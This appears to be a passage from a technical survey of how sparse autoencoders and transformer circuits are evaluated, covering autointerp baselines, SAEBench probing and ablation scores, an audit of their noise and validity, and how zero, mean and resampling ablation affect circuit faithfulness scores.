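The autointerp test used 200 random non-dead latents from each SAE with an L0 of 160. GPT-4o-mini described each latent based on up to 15 of the passages that activated it most strongly, then judged 50 passages where the latent fired and 50 random passages where it didn't. The main scores were 0.87 for a soft-frozen SAE and 0.90 for a fully trained one.

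They also tested sparse probing, which here measures how well a single latent identifies a known concept, and causal editing, which measures whether changing latents can alter one fact without disturbing others. These are the results for BatchTopK SAEs:

| SAE | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
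| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Korznikov and colleagues report baseline scores of 0.87 for autointerp, 0.69 for probing and 0.73 for editing, against 0.90, 0.72 and 0.72 for trained sparse autoencoders. No single baseline achieved all three scores. The autointerp and editing scores come from the soft-frozen decoder, while the probing score comes from the fully frozen decoder, which did much worse on editing.

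Soft-frozen directions are also much less random than the name suggests. A direction can keep a cosine of 0.8 with its starting point and still reach 0.6 with any feature at right angles to that point, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. In Gemma-2-2B's 2,304-dimensional activation space, the best of 73,728 random directions would typically have a cosine of only about 0.09 with a given feature. Korznikov and colleagues correctly calculate that a soft-frozen latent has virtually no chance of matching a given feature exactly, but a cosine of 0.6 could still represent a lot of learning.

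They argue that the decoder directions of ordinary SAEs may not move much further from their starting points. After 5 per cent of its training, one JumpReLU SAE already explained 80 per cent of the variance, close to its final 86 per cent, while most of its decoder directions were still near their random starting points. They also tightened the limit on the soft-frozen decoder to a minimum cosine of 0.95, which means a latent can reach a cosine of only about 0.31 with a feature at right angles to its starting direction. Explained variance fell to 69 per cent, but the SAE still scored 0.64 on probing and 0.68 on editing. This result is better evidence for their view than the one with a minimum cosine of 0.8.

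For autointerp, though, freezing the decoder is the wrong test. The score depends only on when a latent fires, which the encoder determines. If the decoder directions of a fully trained SAE were shuffled among its latents, every latent would fire on the same passages and get the same description and score, but the reconstruction would be ruined because each latent would add some other latent's direction. The soft-frozen SAE kept a trainable encoder, so its high autointerp score is not very surprising.

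The frozen encoder is a fairer baseline because it makes the firing patterns largely random. Only about 30 per cent of its latents scored above 0.7, whereas the fully trained SAE averaged 0.90. In Paulo and colleagues' tests, a completely untrained SAE had a median detection score of 0.54, compared with 0.74 for a trained SAE and 0.51 for descriptions assigned at random. Autointerp scores therefore reflect whether an encoder has learned something. But because about 30 per cent of latents with random directions still scored above 0.7, a few convincing examples are weak evidence that an SAE has found real features.

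Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of current tests, not of SAEs in general. They recommend that anyone proposing a new SAE design train all three baselines alongside it and report the gap on each score. This would be useful, but the autointerp comparison came from a single training run, so a gap as small as 0.03 is weak evidence of a real difference.

### SAEs trained on random transformers

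Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, randomized the language model and left the SAE free to learn. They used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In some versions they replaced all the weights with random numbers of a similar size. In others they kept the trained token embeddings (the vectors that represent each token at the model's input) or used the model as it was before training. They trained a separate TopK SAE on each layer they studied and scored 100 latents from each by fuzzing.

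In the largest model, SAEs trained on the random versions scored about as well as those trained on the real model. The scores separated the two better in the smallest models, which agrees with earlier work on one-layer transformers. A random transformer cannot predict text, so its latents can't be parts of a learned mechanism for doing so, but their descriptions still predicted when they fired almost as well as descriptions of the real model's latents did.

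The likely reason is that a random network still processes the same token similarly each time. If "small" always enters the network as the same vector, its activations will resemble each other, and an SAE can assign a latent to them. When Heap and colleagues, as a control, gave every occurrence of a token a new random vector, autointerp scores fell to near chance.

Many latents in the random models responded to a single token, such as "small", "papers" or "tasks". The explainer described the latent for "small" as responding to adjectives describing size, among other things. That description is too broad, but a fuzzing test with randomly highlighted words would rarely expose the error.

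An SAE could score close to 100 per cent on automated interpretability by having one latent for every token in the vocabulary. Each latent would have an exact description, such as "the word 'small'". Hard negatives would not lower the score, because the descriptions would be correct. But the latents would only show which token the model had just read, which is clear from the input without an SAE.

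To tell such latents apart from more abstract ones, Heap and colleagues measured how a latent's activity is spread over different tokens:

entropy = −Σ p_t log₂ p_t

Here p_t is the share of the latent's total activity that falls on token t, counted over the passages that activate it most strongly. The entropy is 0 for a latent that fires on one token and 3 for a latent whose activity is spread evenly over eight tokens. Average entropy rose from earlier to later layers in the trained models, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract things, but stayed low in the random models.

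Only the trained models had latents that fired on many different tokens and still matched their descriptions, so high entropy together with a matching description is more informative than high entropy alone. High entropy does not show that a latent is meaningful, since the control with fresh random vectors had high entropy and no interpretable latents.

Heap and colleagues consider the reply that a random network does compute something, since it preserves, and may even sharpen, the sparse structure already present in language. An SAE that finds single-token latents in such a network may therefore be describing it correctly. However, if a network that has learned nothing can produce high scores, a high score on a trained network is not evidence of learned computation, as it is usually taken to be. Their entropy results do suggest that SAEs find more in trained networks than in random ones.

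### Interpretability and steering

Steering means changing a model's output by adding a latent's direction to its activations while it writes. If x is the activation, v the latent's decoder direction, m a typical scale for the latent (such as its largest value) and α the strength of the push, then

x_steered = x + α m v

Steering therefore depends mostly on the decoder direction, which autointerp does not use. A trained SAE's encoder and decoder are related, though, so interpretable latents might still steer better. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?* with 90 SAEs across three language models, five designs and six sparsity levels. They measured interpretability with the SAEBench procedure. For steering, a judge rated whether the output expressed the intended concept, followed the user's instruction and read fluently. The steering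 score was the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a very low rating on any one made the score low.

Across all 90 SAEs, Kendall's rank correlation between interpretability and steering scores was 0.30 (95 per cent interval 0.16 to 0.42). In a random pair of SAEs, the more interpretable one is also better at steering about 65 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if the scores were unrelated.

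The correlation depended heavily on sparsity. It was 0.54 among SAEs with an L0 of about 50, 0.18 at about 160, and −0.22 at about 520, though only the first is clearly different from zero. When Wang and colleagues compared SAEs of matched sparsity and averaged the results, the correlation was 0.17, with an interval that included zero. Part of the overall correlation may therefore exist because sparser SAEs do better on both scores.

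Wang and colleagues then looked for the latents that steer best by amplifying each one and measuring how much this changed the model's confidence in its most likely next tokens. Choosing latents that caused a large change improved steering scores by 53 per cent on average over the best earlier selection method. Among the chosen latents, the correlation between interpretability and steering fell to about zero. Selecting latents this way may have weakened the correlation by narrowing the differences between SAEs, but the result gives little reason to use autointerp scores to choose an SAE for steering.

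### What the score measures

A latent can be interpretable without being a feature the model uses. It may track a property of the text that the model represents but never acts on, or one that is only present in the input, as in the random transformers. Zhang and Wang therefore treat interpretability as necessary but not sufficient for using latents to explain a model's behaviour. The autointerp score is narrower than interpretability. It measures how well one model, given a short description written by another, predicts a latent's firing on a particular mix of passages.

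Tests of when a latent fires can be enough for some purposes, such as sorting a large collection of documents by topic. That task needs latents with accurate descriptions and good sensitivity, whether or not the model uses them. But these tests alone can't show that a latent affected the model's answer, which is the evidence needed to explain why the model refused a request.

A latent may not need to be interpretable from the text that activates it, because some latents are easier to understand from their effects. Paulo and colleagues found one that made Gemma 2 9B produce words about reputation, although the text that activated it had no simple pattern. Its detection score was only 0.6, so a researcher who kept only high-scoring latents would probably have discarded it.

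To find such latents, they introduced intervention scoring, which changes a latent while the model is generating text, then measures how much easier it becomes for another model to guess the latent's description from that text. Latents from a trained SAE scored higher than those from a random one. Latents with low fuzzing scores tended to get slightly higher intervention scores than those with high fuzzing scores, which suggests that the two methods detect different kinds of latent.

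A strong enough intervention can inflate a latent's intervention score by making the model produce the same words whatever the prompt, an effect that is very easy to describe. Paulo and colleagues therefore compare latents only at equal intervention strength, measured by how much the intervention changes the model's next-token predictions.

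## Benchmark scores from probing and ablating latents

An SAE can reconstruct activations well and have latents that are easy to describe, yet be of little use for a practical task such as detecting a topic or removing a bias. Karvonen and colleagues built SAEBench so that researchers would stop judging new designs mainly on the sparsity–reconstruction frontier. The suite has eight tests. Three measure loss recovered, autointerp and absorption, and a fourth measures whether suppressing latents makes a model forget dangerous biology without harming its other knowledge. The other four, sparse probing, spurious correlation removal (SCR), targeted probe perturbation (TPP) and RAVEL, check latents against concepts that people labelled in advance. Karvonen and colleagues decided against a single overall score because any weighting would be arbitrary.

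### How the scores work

Sparse probing reads latents without changing them. For a concept such as "this text is in French", the test averages each latent over the tokens of each text and picks the k latents whose averages differ most between French texts and others. It then trains a simple classifier, or probe, on only those k latents and measures its accuracy on new texts. SAEBench has 35 such tasks from five datasets, with k set to 1, 2 or 5.

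A later addition to the suite, sae-probes, uses 113 datasets and tunes the probe more carefully. It is based on *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), which found that probes using SAE latents did not consistently beat simple methods that don't use an SAE. A high sparse-probing score therefore means that a few latents capture the concept, not that the SAE is the best way to detect it.

SCR deletes latents. Suppose a probe learns to tell professors from nurses using biographies in which every professor is a man and every nurse is a woman. It will pick up gender as well as profession. SCR tests whether deleting a few latents can remove the gender part:

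1. Train one probe for profession on the biased biographies and another for gender.
2. Find the N latents that contribute most to the gender probe, using the formula below.
3. Set those latents to zero, without retraining the profession probe.
4. Measure the profession probe's accuracy on biographies with every combination of gender and profession.

contribution = (decoder direction · probe weights) × (latent's mean for one gender − its mean for the other)

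SCR = (accuracy after deletion − accuracy before) / (accuracy of an unbiased probe − accuracy before)

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues introduced both SCR and TPP in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024). With the small model Pythia-70M, the best SAE raised accuracy on professors and nurses from 72 to 91 per cent. If an unbiased probe reached 95 per cent, the SCR score would be 19/23, or 0.83.

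TPP needs no biased data. It trains a separate probe for each of several classes, such as five professions, and deletes the N latents that contribute most to one of them:

TPP = average fall in accuracy of the targeted probe − average fall in accuracy of the other probes

If deleting the "dentist" latents costs the dentist probe 20 percentage points and the others 2, the TPP score is 0.18.

RAVEL copies latent values between prompts instead of deleting them. Given prompts about Paris and Tokyo, training selects which latents to copy from the Tokyo prompt to the Paris prompt so that the model places Paris in Japan but still completes "People in Paris speak" with "French". The score averages a cause score, which measures whether the country changed, and an isolation score, which measures whether the other facts stayed the same.

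Only SCR and TPP use zero ablation. RAVEL is closer to resampling, since the new values come from another prompt. It is also the only one of the four that measures the language model's answers. Karvonen and colleagues chose zero ablation for SCR and TPP because it is a stricter test of whether a concept has been isolated. Changing a few latents by a large amount can alter a model's behaviour even when many others carry the same concept, but setting latents to zero removes the concept only if they include every latent that carries it.

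Chanin showed another advantage of intervening on latents. The test took an SAE from Gemma Scope, shuffled its decoder directions among its latents, and also built a random SAE with the same L0. These are the scores on a reduced version of the benchmark:

| Score | Original SAE | Shuffled decoder | Random SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing (k = 5) | 0.858 | 0.857 | 0.744 |
| sae-probes (k = 5) | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.745 |
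| Autointerp | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.694 |
| SCR (N = 10) | 0.208 | −0.002 | −0.002 |
| TPP (N = 10) | 0.046 | 0.004 | 0.002 |
| RAVEL | 0.697 | 0.290 | 0.291 |

Shuffling the decoder made almost no difference to sparse probing and autointerp scores, because both use only the encoder. It lowered SCR, TPP and RAVEL scores to the level of the random SAE. The random SAE still scored 0.744 on sparse probing, so a score means little without a null baseline. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* also recommends null baselines for measures of whether two training runs learn the same latents.

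### Scoring one SAE five times

The shuffling test was a side experiment in Chanin's audit of six SAEBench scores. In the main part of the audit, Chanin repeated each test on the same SAE, tracked the scores through training, and checked them against known features in synthetic data.

For the repeat measurements, Chanin scored a Gemma Scope SAE with about 65,000 latents five times, changing only the random seed. The coefficient of variation (CV) is the standard deviation of the five scores divided by their mean. The last column gives the smallest gap between two SAEs, each scored once, that is significant at the 95 per cent level. This gap is as large as 3.93 standard deviations partly because five runs give only a rough estimate of the noise.

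| Score | CV | Mean | Standard deviation | Smallest reliable gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes (k = 5) | 0.2% | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.008 |
| RAVEL | 0.2% | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| Sparse probing (k = 5) | 0.3% | 0.852 | 0.003 | 0.012 |
| Autointerp | 0.5% | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| Sparse probing (k = 1) | 1.2% | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| TPP (N = 500) | 2.8% | 0.345 | 0.010 | 0.039 |
| SCR (N = 10) | 4.4% | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
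| SCR (N = 500) | 6.2% | 0.351 | 0.022 | 0.086 |
| TPP (N = 50) | 23% | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |

When N = 10 latents were deleted, the coefficient of variation (CV) of TPP reached 39 per cent, partly because TPP scores are close to zero when few latents are deleted, so noise is large relative to the score. TPP at N = 50 and SCR at N = 500 have almost the same standard deviation, but their CVs are 23 and 6 per cent. Even so, a researcher who scored two SAEs once each on TPP at N = 50 would need a gap nearly as large as the typical score to tell them apart.

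RAVEL's low noise is slightly misleading because it comes from averaging two noisier scores. The cause and isolation scores each had a standard deviation of about 0.02, but their average had one of only 0.001, so the two must have moved in opposite directions from run to run. The balance between changing the country and leaving the other facts alone probably differed slightly in each run.

### Following the scores through training

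A score for SAE quality should normally improve as an SAE trains. Chanin trained two BatchTopK and two Matryoshka SAEs on Gemma-2-2B for 1.5 billion tokens each and scored them at intervals. Reconstruction, sparse probing, sae-probes, autointerp and RAVEL's combined score all improved. At N = 500, SCR and TPP fell for all four SAEs. TPP also fell for all four at N = 50 and N = 100, but rose at N = 10. SCR at N = 10 fell for both BatchTopK SAEs, by 0.065 and 0.033 per billion tokens. Over the whole run, both declines exceed the smallest reliable gap.

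Chanin's finding that SCR and TPP fall during training seems to contradict the 2024 paper by Karvonen and colleagues, which reported that both scores rose and treated the rise as a sanity check. But their SAEs trained for only 200 million tokens, whereas Chanin measured the trend from 100 million tokens onwards. Both results would hold if the scores rise quickly and then slowly decline. Chanin concludes that the falling scores imply an untrained SAE is better than a trained one. This goes too far, because the analysis left out the untrained SAEs.

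In the 2024 paper, an untrained, randomly initialized ReLU SAE scored relatively well on TPP, probably because about 9,000 of its latents were active at once. SAEBench's TPP scores also tended to be best at an L0 above 400, far higher than most researchers would choose.

A score must also distinguish between SAEs. Chanin divided the spread of the four SAEs' average scores by the typical change in score from one checkpoint to the next. This ratio was 14.2 for explained variance, between 5.4 and 6.6 for sae-probes, 1.8 for autointerp, and about 1 or less for RAVEL's cause and isolation scores taken separately.

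Small changes to one design were much harder to detect. Chanin trained four versions of a Matryoshka SAE, three times each, varying only how many nested sets of latents each training step used. The choice of version accounted for 27 per cent of the variation in sae-probes scores at k = 1 and 25 per cent at k = 5. For SCR and TPP at N = 10, it accounted for 9 and 10 per cent, which is hard to distinguish from chance. On both SCR and TPP, a different version scored highest in each of the three repeats.

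The sae-probes score was the most reliable of those aimed at latent quality, but three-quarters of its variation still came from something other than the design. This experiment can't show how much of that is due to flaws in the benchmark, because the four versions may be so close in quality that even a perfect metric would barely separate them.

### Comparing the scores with known features

To test whether the scores track quality, Chanin used the synthetic data from SynthSAEBench to train 35 SAEs, covering five designs at seven levels of L0, and to build synthetic versions of the sparse probing, SCR and TPP tasks. Some probing tasks were to detect whether a particular feature was firing, while others used combinations, such as whether either of two features was firing. The table gives rank correlations between each score and MCC or firing F1 across the 35 SAEs, where +1 means that the two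 measures rank the SAEs identically. The probing tasks in the table use single features unless marked, and all tasks use features common enough for the SAEs to have learned.

| Score | Correlation with MCC | Correlation with F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing (k = 16) | +0.49 | −0.22 |
| Sparse probing, combined features (k = 16) | +0.87 | +0.51 |
| TPP (N = 10) | −0.03 | −0.69 |
| TPP (N = 500) | +0.60 | −0.49 |
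| SCR (N = 10) | +0.65 | +0.41 |
| SCR (N = 100) | −0.15 | −0.34 |
| SCR (N = 500) | −0.64 | −0.42 |

SCR's correlation with MCC reverses as N grows, so at N = 500 the SAEs with more accurate directions tend to score worse. At N = 10, SCR does track quality among the 35 trained SAEs, but 11 of them still scored higher than the perfect SAE that Chanin built by hand from the true features.

At N = 10, TPP was uncorrelated with MCC for features that the SAEs could have learned, but had a correlation of +0.42 for features that were probably too rare to have a latent. Sparse probing did better on this check, with little or no positive correlation for the rare features. But it was too easy, as nearly every SAE identified single features with over 99 per cent accuracy at k = 16, while their MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

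Chanin recommends dropping both SCR and TPP. The case against TPP is strong, because its score falls during training at the settings where it is least noisy. The case against SCR depends more on N. Karvonen and colleagues based their main results on N = 20 and warned that comparisons between designs broke down at N = 500, so the largest reversal is at a setting they advised against. At N = 10, SCR's correlation with MCC is within the range of sparse probing's. That correlation was less stable when Chanin changed the synthetic data, ranging from +0.90 to −0.10, but each figure comes from only five SAEs.

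The audit has other limits, most of which Chanin lists. The training results come from one language model, and the four longest runs were not repeated. Chanin could not compare Autointerp and RAVEL with known features, so there is no evidence that their more stable scores measure the right thing. The audit did not cover the absorption or unlearning tests.

Still, the findings weaken some earlier results. Matryoshka SAEs came first on five SAEBench scores, including SCR and TPP, so the evidence for their lead now comes mainly from absorption, RAVEL and sparse probing. Researchers continue to use SCR and TPP. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026), which appeared six months after the audit, uses both.

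### Why deleting latents can penalize a better dictionary

Chanin's results show that SCR can give a perfect SAE a lower score than a flawed one, but they do not establish why. One likely cause is that SCR ablates the same number of latents in every SAE, regardless of how many each SAE uses for the concept.

Suppose an SAE's only latents are "professor", "nurse", "man" and "woman". The biased probe adds 1 for "professor" and for "man", subtracts 1 for "nurse" and for "woman", and predicts "professor" if the total is positive. On balanced data it is right about male professors (+2) and female nurses (−2) but is at chance on female professors and male nurses (0), so its accuracy is 75 per cent. A second SAE splits each of the four concepts between two latents, each active on half the cases, such as one for younger men and one for older men.

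| Latents deleted | Four-latent SAE | Split SAE |
|---|---|---|
| N = 2 | Accuracy 100%, SCR = 1 | Accuracy 87.5%, SCR = 0.5 |
| N = 4 | Accuracy 50%, SCR = −1 | Accuracy 100%, SCR = 1 |

Ablating N = 2 latents removes both gender latents from the four-latent SAE and nothing else. Ablating N = 4 removes its profession latents too, but removes only gender latents from the split SAE. Changing N therefore reverses the ranking of the two SAEs, even though the SAEs are the same.

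The example exaggerates the damage, because a real SAE has thousands of other latents that could be deleted before "professor". The extra deletions would fall on latents loosely associated with gender, only some of which would matter for profession. But ablation in Chanin's synthetic tasks still removed more latents than necessary. The unwanted concept was either a single feature or a choice of two, so removing it from the perfect SAE required deleting only one or two latents. Setting N = 10 deleted at least eight more.

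These extra deletions may have caused its low score, but that is a conjecture. It would fit the fall in SCR's correlation with MCC as N grew, but TPP's correlation with MCC rose over the same range, so it can't fully explain the results for both scores. A direct test would choose N separately for each SAE, for instance by deleting latents until the gender probe's accuracy fell to chance. The 2024 paper left the choice of N as an open problem, since nobody knows how many latents a good SAE should use for a concept.

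A second possible cause is that several classes can share an accurate latent. An SAE might reasonably have a "licensed profession" latent that fires for accountants, architects, attorneys and dentists. Deleting it to damage the dentist probe would also damage the other three, which lowers TPP. If absorption had moved that direction into a separate latent for each profession, deleting the dentist latent would do less damage to the other probes, and TPP would rise. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* (2025) addresses a similar problem in concept removal by suppressing a unit less strongly at values that several concepts share. This explanation is also unproven, and SAEBench provides some evidence against it. Matryoshka SAEs had the least absorption and the best TPP scores, so sharing cannot have been the main influence there.

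### Activations and interventions

Sparse probing did better in Chanin's audit than the deletion scores, but it selects latents by how their activity varies with a concept. Researchers often use the same kind of evidence to decide which latents to edit. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) examined whether this evidence can predict what an edit will do.

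In general, observing activations on ordinary text cannot show how editing them would change the model's output. Suppose two numbers in an activation are always equal on ordinary text, and the output depends only on the second. The first number predicts the output perfectly, but changing it has no effect. More ordinary text would not reveal which number matters, because the two never differ. Guo and colleagues prove more generally that if an edit moves activations, on average, in a direction in which activations on ordinary prompts do not vary, observations alone cannot determine the size or even the sign of the edit's effect.

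With access to the model's weights, a researcher can estimate the effect from gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to a small change in each number:

estimated effect = average over prompts of (edit · gradient of the output)

Guo and colleagues compared this estimate with predictions from linear probes on GPT-2, Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, using one SAE for each model. The tasks included naming capitals and simple arithmetic. When zeroing a single latent changed the output, the gradient had correctly predicted the direction of the change in 91 to 97 per cent of cases, depending on the model, compared with 17 to 35 per cent for the probes.

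The probes' scores look worse than guessing partly because a prediction of no change counted as wrong. The probes read only the last token, so they predicted no change for any latent that fired only on earlier tokens. When Guo and colleagues used probes that averaged over all tokens, most of this problem disappeared, but they still overestimated the effects.

The difference also affected which latents a researcher would choose. On every task and model compared, sets of up to ten latents chosen by gradient had larger effects on new prompts than sets chosen by correlation or probe weights. The gradient-chosen sets also beat a more sophisticated discovery method on average in three of the four models, all but Gemma-2-2B.

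A good sparse-probing score is therefore weak evidence that editing the chosen latents will change what the model does. SCR and TPP do not measure this either, because they edit latents but measure the effect on a probe the researcher trained. The gradient estimate is better evidence, but only for modest edits. When Guo and colleagues pushed latents to five times their largest observed value, the estimate was off by more than half for most of them.

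## How zero, mean and resampling ablation set a circuit's faithfulness score

To test a circuit's faithfulness, researchers ablate everything outside it, which is far more of the model than a few latents. The score depends on both the circuit and what replaces the ablated parts.

The most studied example is indirect object identification (IOI). Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", even small models predict "Mary". Researchers usually measure this behaviour by the logit difference, the model's raw score for "Mary" minus its raw score for "John".

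### Three definitions of faithfulness

Let m(M) be the full model's logit difference, m(C) the logit difference after ablating everything outside circuit C, and m(∅) the logit difference after ablating every component, which leaves an empty circuit. Three definitions are common:

plain ratio = m(C) / m(M)

normalized faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

KL divergence = Σ p_M(t) × ln(p_M(t) / p_C(t))

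In the last formula, p_M(t) and p_C(t) are the probabilities that the full model and the circuit assign to t as the next token, and the sum runs over the vocabulary.

The plain ratio is 1 when the circuit matches the full model's logit difference, but an empty circuit can score well above 0 if the ablated model still favors the right answer. Normalizing sets the empty circuit's score to 0. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, and *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) both use the normalized version. The second paper adds a completeness score, which applies the same formula after ablating the circuit itself, so a perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0.

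Either ratio can exceed 1, which means the circuit beats the full model. A researcher looking for the parts that help the model succeed may welcome this, but someone who wants to explain what the model does should count it as an error, because the circuit has left out parts that make the right answer less likely. Mueller and colleagues therefore average two scores over a range of circuit sizes. The first is faithfulness, where higher is better, and the second is its distance from 1, where 0 is best. A method whose circuits had a faithfulness of 1.2 at every size would score 1.2 on the first and 0.2 on the second.

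KL divergence is 0 when the circuit's predictions are identical to the model's, and it grows as they diverge. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) uses it on the prediction after the last token of the prompt. Unlike the logit difference, it covers every possible next word. Suppose the full model gives "Mary" a probability of 60 per cent, "John" 20 per cent and all other words 20 per cent, while the circuit gives them 30, 10 and 60 per cent. "Mary" is three times as likely as "John" in both cases, so the logit difference is the same and the plain ratio is a perfect 1. But the circuit gives most of its probability to other words, and the KL divergence is 0.33 (if those words keep the same probabilities relative to one another).

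### What each ablation removes

Zero ablation deletes everything a component contributes, including anything constant across prompts. Zero has no special meaning inside most models. If one of an attention head's outputs is always close to 10, replacing it with 0 gives later layers an input they never received in training. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) notes that zero is typically outside the normal range unless the model's training included randomly dropping layers.

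Mean ablation replaces a component's output with its average over a dataset. This removes whatever varies across that dataset and keeps whatever is constant. The answer to every IOI prompt is a name, so a signal meaning "the next word is a name" survives averaging over IOI prompts but would largely disappear if researchers averaged over ordinary web text. The average can also be a value that the component never produces, since a component that outputs only +3 or −3 may have a mean of 0. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) calls mean ablation only "slightly more principled" than zero ablation.

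Resampling ablation replaces a component's value with the value it takes on another prompt, either a random one from the same dataset or a counterfactual, a version of the original edited to change the answer. This removes the component's information about what differs between the two prompts and inserts the other prompt's information. The component does produce each of these values on some prompt, but the combination of values across components may be new to the model, as when some components respond to the name Mary from one prompt and others to Alice from the other.

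The choice of counterfactual also determines which components seem to matter. In Heimersheim and Nanda's example, the prompt is "The Colosseum is in". Replacing its activations with those from "The Louvre is in" shows where the model handles the landmark, while using those from an Italian version of the sentence shows where it handles the language.

Resampling and mean ablation can give different results even after averaging over many prompts. Suppose a component outputs +3 on half of the prompts and −3 on the rest, and a later ReLU turns negative values into zero. Under mean ablation, the ReLU receives 0 and outputs 0. Under resampling, it outputs 3 half of the time and 0 otherwise, which averages 1.5.

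### A worked example

Suppose three components, A, B and C, add directly to the logit difference. A contributes +3 on a prompt and −3 on its counterfactual, in which the two names swap roles. B contributes +2 on both, perhaps because "Mary" is a more common word than "John". C contributes +1 on the prompt and −1 on the counterfactual. The full model's logit difference on the prompt is 3 + 2 + 1 = 6. The proposed circuit is A alone, and mean ablation averages over the prompt and its counterfactual.

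| | Zero | Mean | Counterfactual resampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement for B | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Replacement for C | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Circuit's logit difference | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| Empty circuit's logit difference | 0 | 2 | −2 |
| Plain ratio | 50% | 83% | 67% |
| Normalized faithfulness | 50% | 75% | 75% |

The plain ratio for the same circuit on the same prompt ranges from 50 to 83 per cent, depending on the ablation method. It is highest under mean ablation because B, which is not in the circuit, still contributes its full 2.

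In this example, normalizing makes the mean ablation and resampling scores agree exactly, because the components' contributions add up and each mean lies halfway between the component's two values. Later layers in real networks respond nonlinearly, so normalizing will not always make the scores agree.

Zero ablation still gives a lower score, because it treats B's constant 2 as part of the behaviour to explain. A circuit of B alone would have a normalized faithfulness of 33 per cent under zero ablation and 0 under mean and resampling ablation. Researchers therefore can't say whether B belongs in the circuit until they decide whether a fixed preference for "Mary" is part of the task.

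### Six choices in one test

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, showed how much such decisions affect the scores of published circuits. They list six choices that a researcher makes in any ablation test:

| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Size of the parts | Layers, attention heads, neurons or SAE latents |
| Kind of part | Nodes, edges or whole paths from input to output |
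| Replacement value | Zero, mean, resampled or noisy |
| Token positions | All of them, or only specific ones |
| Direction | Break a normal run, or repair a corrupted one |
| Set | The circuit, or everything outside it |

They reviewed seven earlier studies and found that no two had made the same six choices.

Ablating a node replaces a component's output for every later component that reads it, while ablating an edge replaces it for only one of them. Suppose a circuit has three heads, P, Q and R, with edges from P to Q and from Q to R. If a researcher ablates only the nodes outside the circuit, P can still send information directly to R, so the test covers a larger circuit than the one the researcher proposed. Ablating every edge outside the circuit blocks this direct path.

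When components back each other up, their measured importance depends on whether the researcher breaks them in a normal run or restores them in a corrupted one. Heimersheim and Nanda describe two heads that can each produce the right answer alone. Breaking one head in a normal run changes nothing, so neither looks important, but restoring one head's normal output in a run on a corrupted prompt brings back the right answer. If the answer requires both heads, breaking either one destroys it, and restoring only one doesn't bring it back.

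### Three published circuits, tested again

Miller and colleagues applied different combinations of these choices to existing circuits. The best known is the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small, which Kevin Wang and colleagues published in 2023. Wang's team reported that it recovers 87 per cent of the full model's logit difference. They mean-ablated nodes at specific token positions, using averages from prompts that contained three unrelated names.

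Ablating edges instead of nodes raised the score substantially. Ablating edges at specific token positions gave a median score well over 100 per cent, even though this version of the test best matches the published circuit. Resampling gave lower scores than mean ablation, but the difference was statistically clear only for nodes. Ablating at every token position also lowered the score, while using more prompts to compute the mean raised it.

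The score also depended on whether averaging came before or after division. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 2 on both. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 2/2.5, or 80 per cent. Computing a percentage for each prompt first gives 50 and 200 per cent, which average 125 per cent. The original 87 per cent came from dividing the averages, and averaging the per-prompt percentages gave a substantially higher figure.

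Scores for individual prompts varied widely, and a few reached tens of thousands of per cent, probably because the full model's logit difference on those prompts was close to zero. A reasonable average can therefore hide large errors that cancel out.

Another circuit, in a four-layer model, predicts the next argument name in Python documentation. Its discoverers had tested it by resampling nodes. When Miller and colleagues ablated edges instead, mean ablation gave much higher scores than resampling, so the discoverers' confidence in their circuit could have depended on which method they used. Restricting the circuit to its published token positions lowered its scores, which suggests that important computation happens at positions the circuit leaves out.

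The effect is largest for the sports-facts circuit in Pythia-2.8B, whose task is to say whether an athlete plays football, baseball or basketball. Mean-ablating the entire model leaves about 33 per cent accuracy, as expected from guessing among three sports. Under resampling ablation, both the fully ablated model and the circuit have 0 per cent accuracy.

Accuracy is zero, which is worse than guessing, because the counterfactual athlete always plays a different sport. Suppose the circuit adds 3 to the score for the right sport, while the resampled components add 4 to the score for a wrong one. The model will get every question wrong even though the circuit raises the score for the right answer. The result is also only weak evidence against the original research, which aimed to locate where the model recalls the fact, not to find every component it needs. Ablating the circuit destroyed performance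 under both methods, which supports the claim about location.

### Optimal ablation

Ablating a component deletes information that later layers need, which is the effect researchers want to measure. Li and Janson argue in *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) that a bad replacement value can do further harm by inserting misleading information, which they call spoofing. The sports-facts result is an extreme case, because resampling supplied evidence for the wrong sport.

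Their remedy is to replace the component with whichever constant does the least damage:

a* = the value of a that minimizes E[loss(model with the component fixed at a, full model)]

They use KL divergence as the loss on language tasks and find a* by gradient descent. No other replacement that ignores the prompt can have a lower average loss. Zero and the mean are constants, so at best they match a*. Resampling from random prompts uses a mixture of constants, and the average loss of a mixture can't be lower than that of its best constant.

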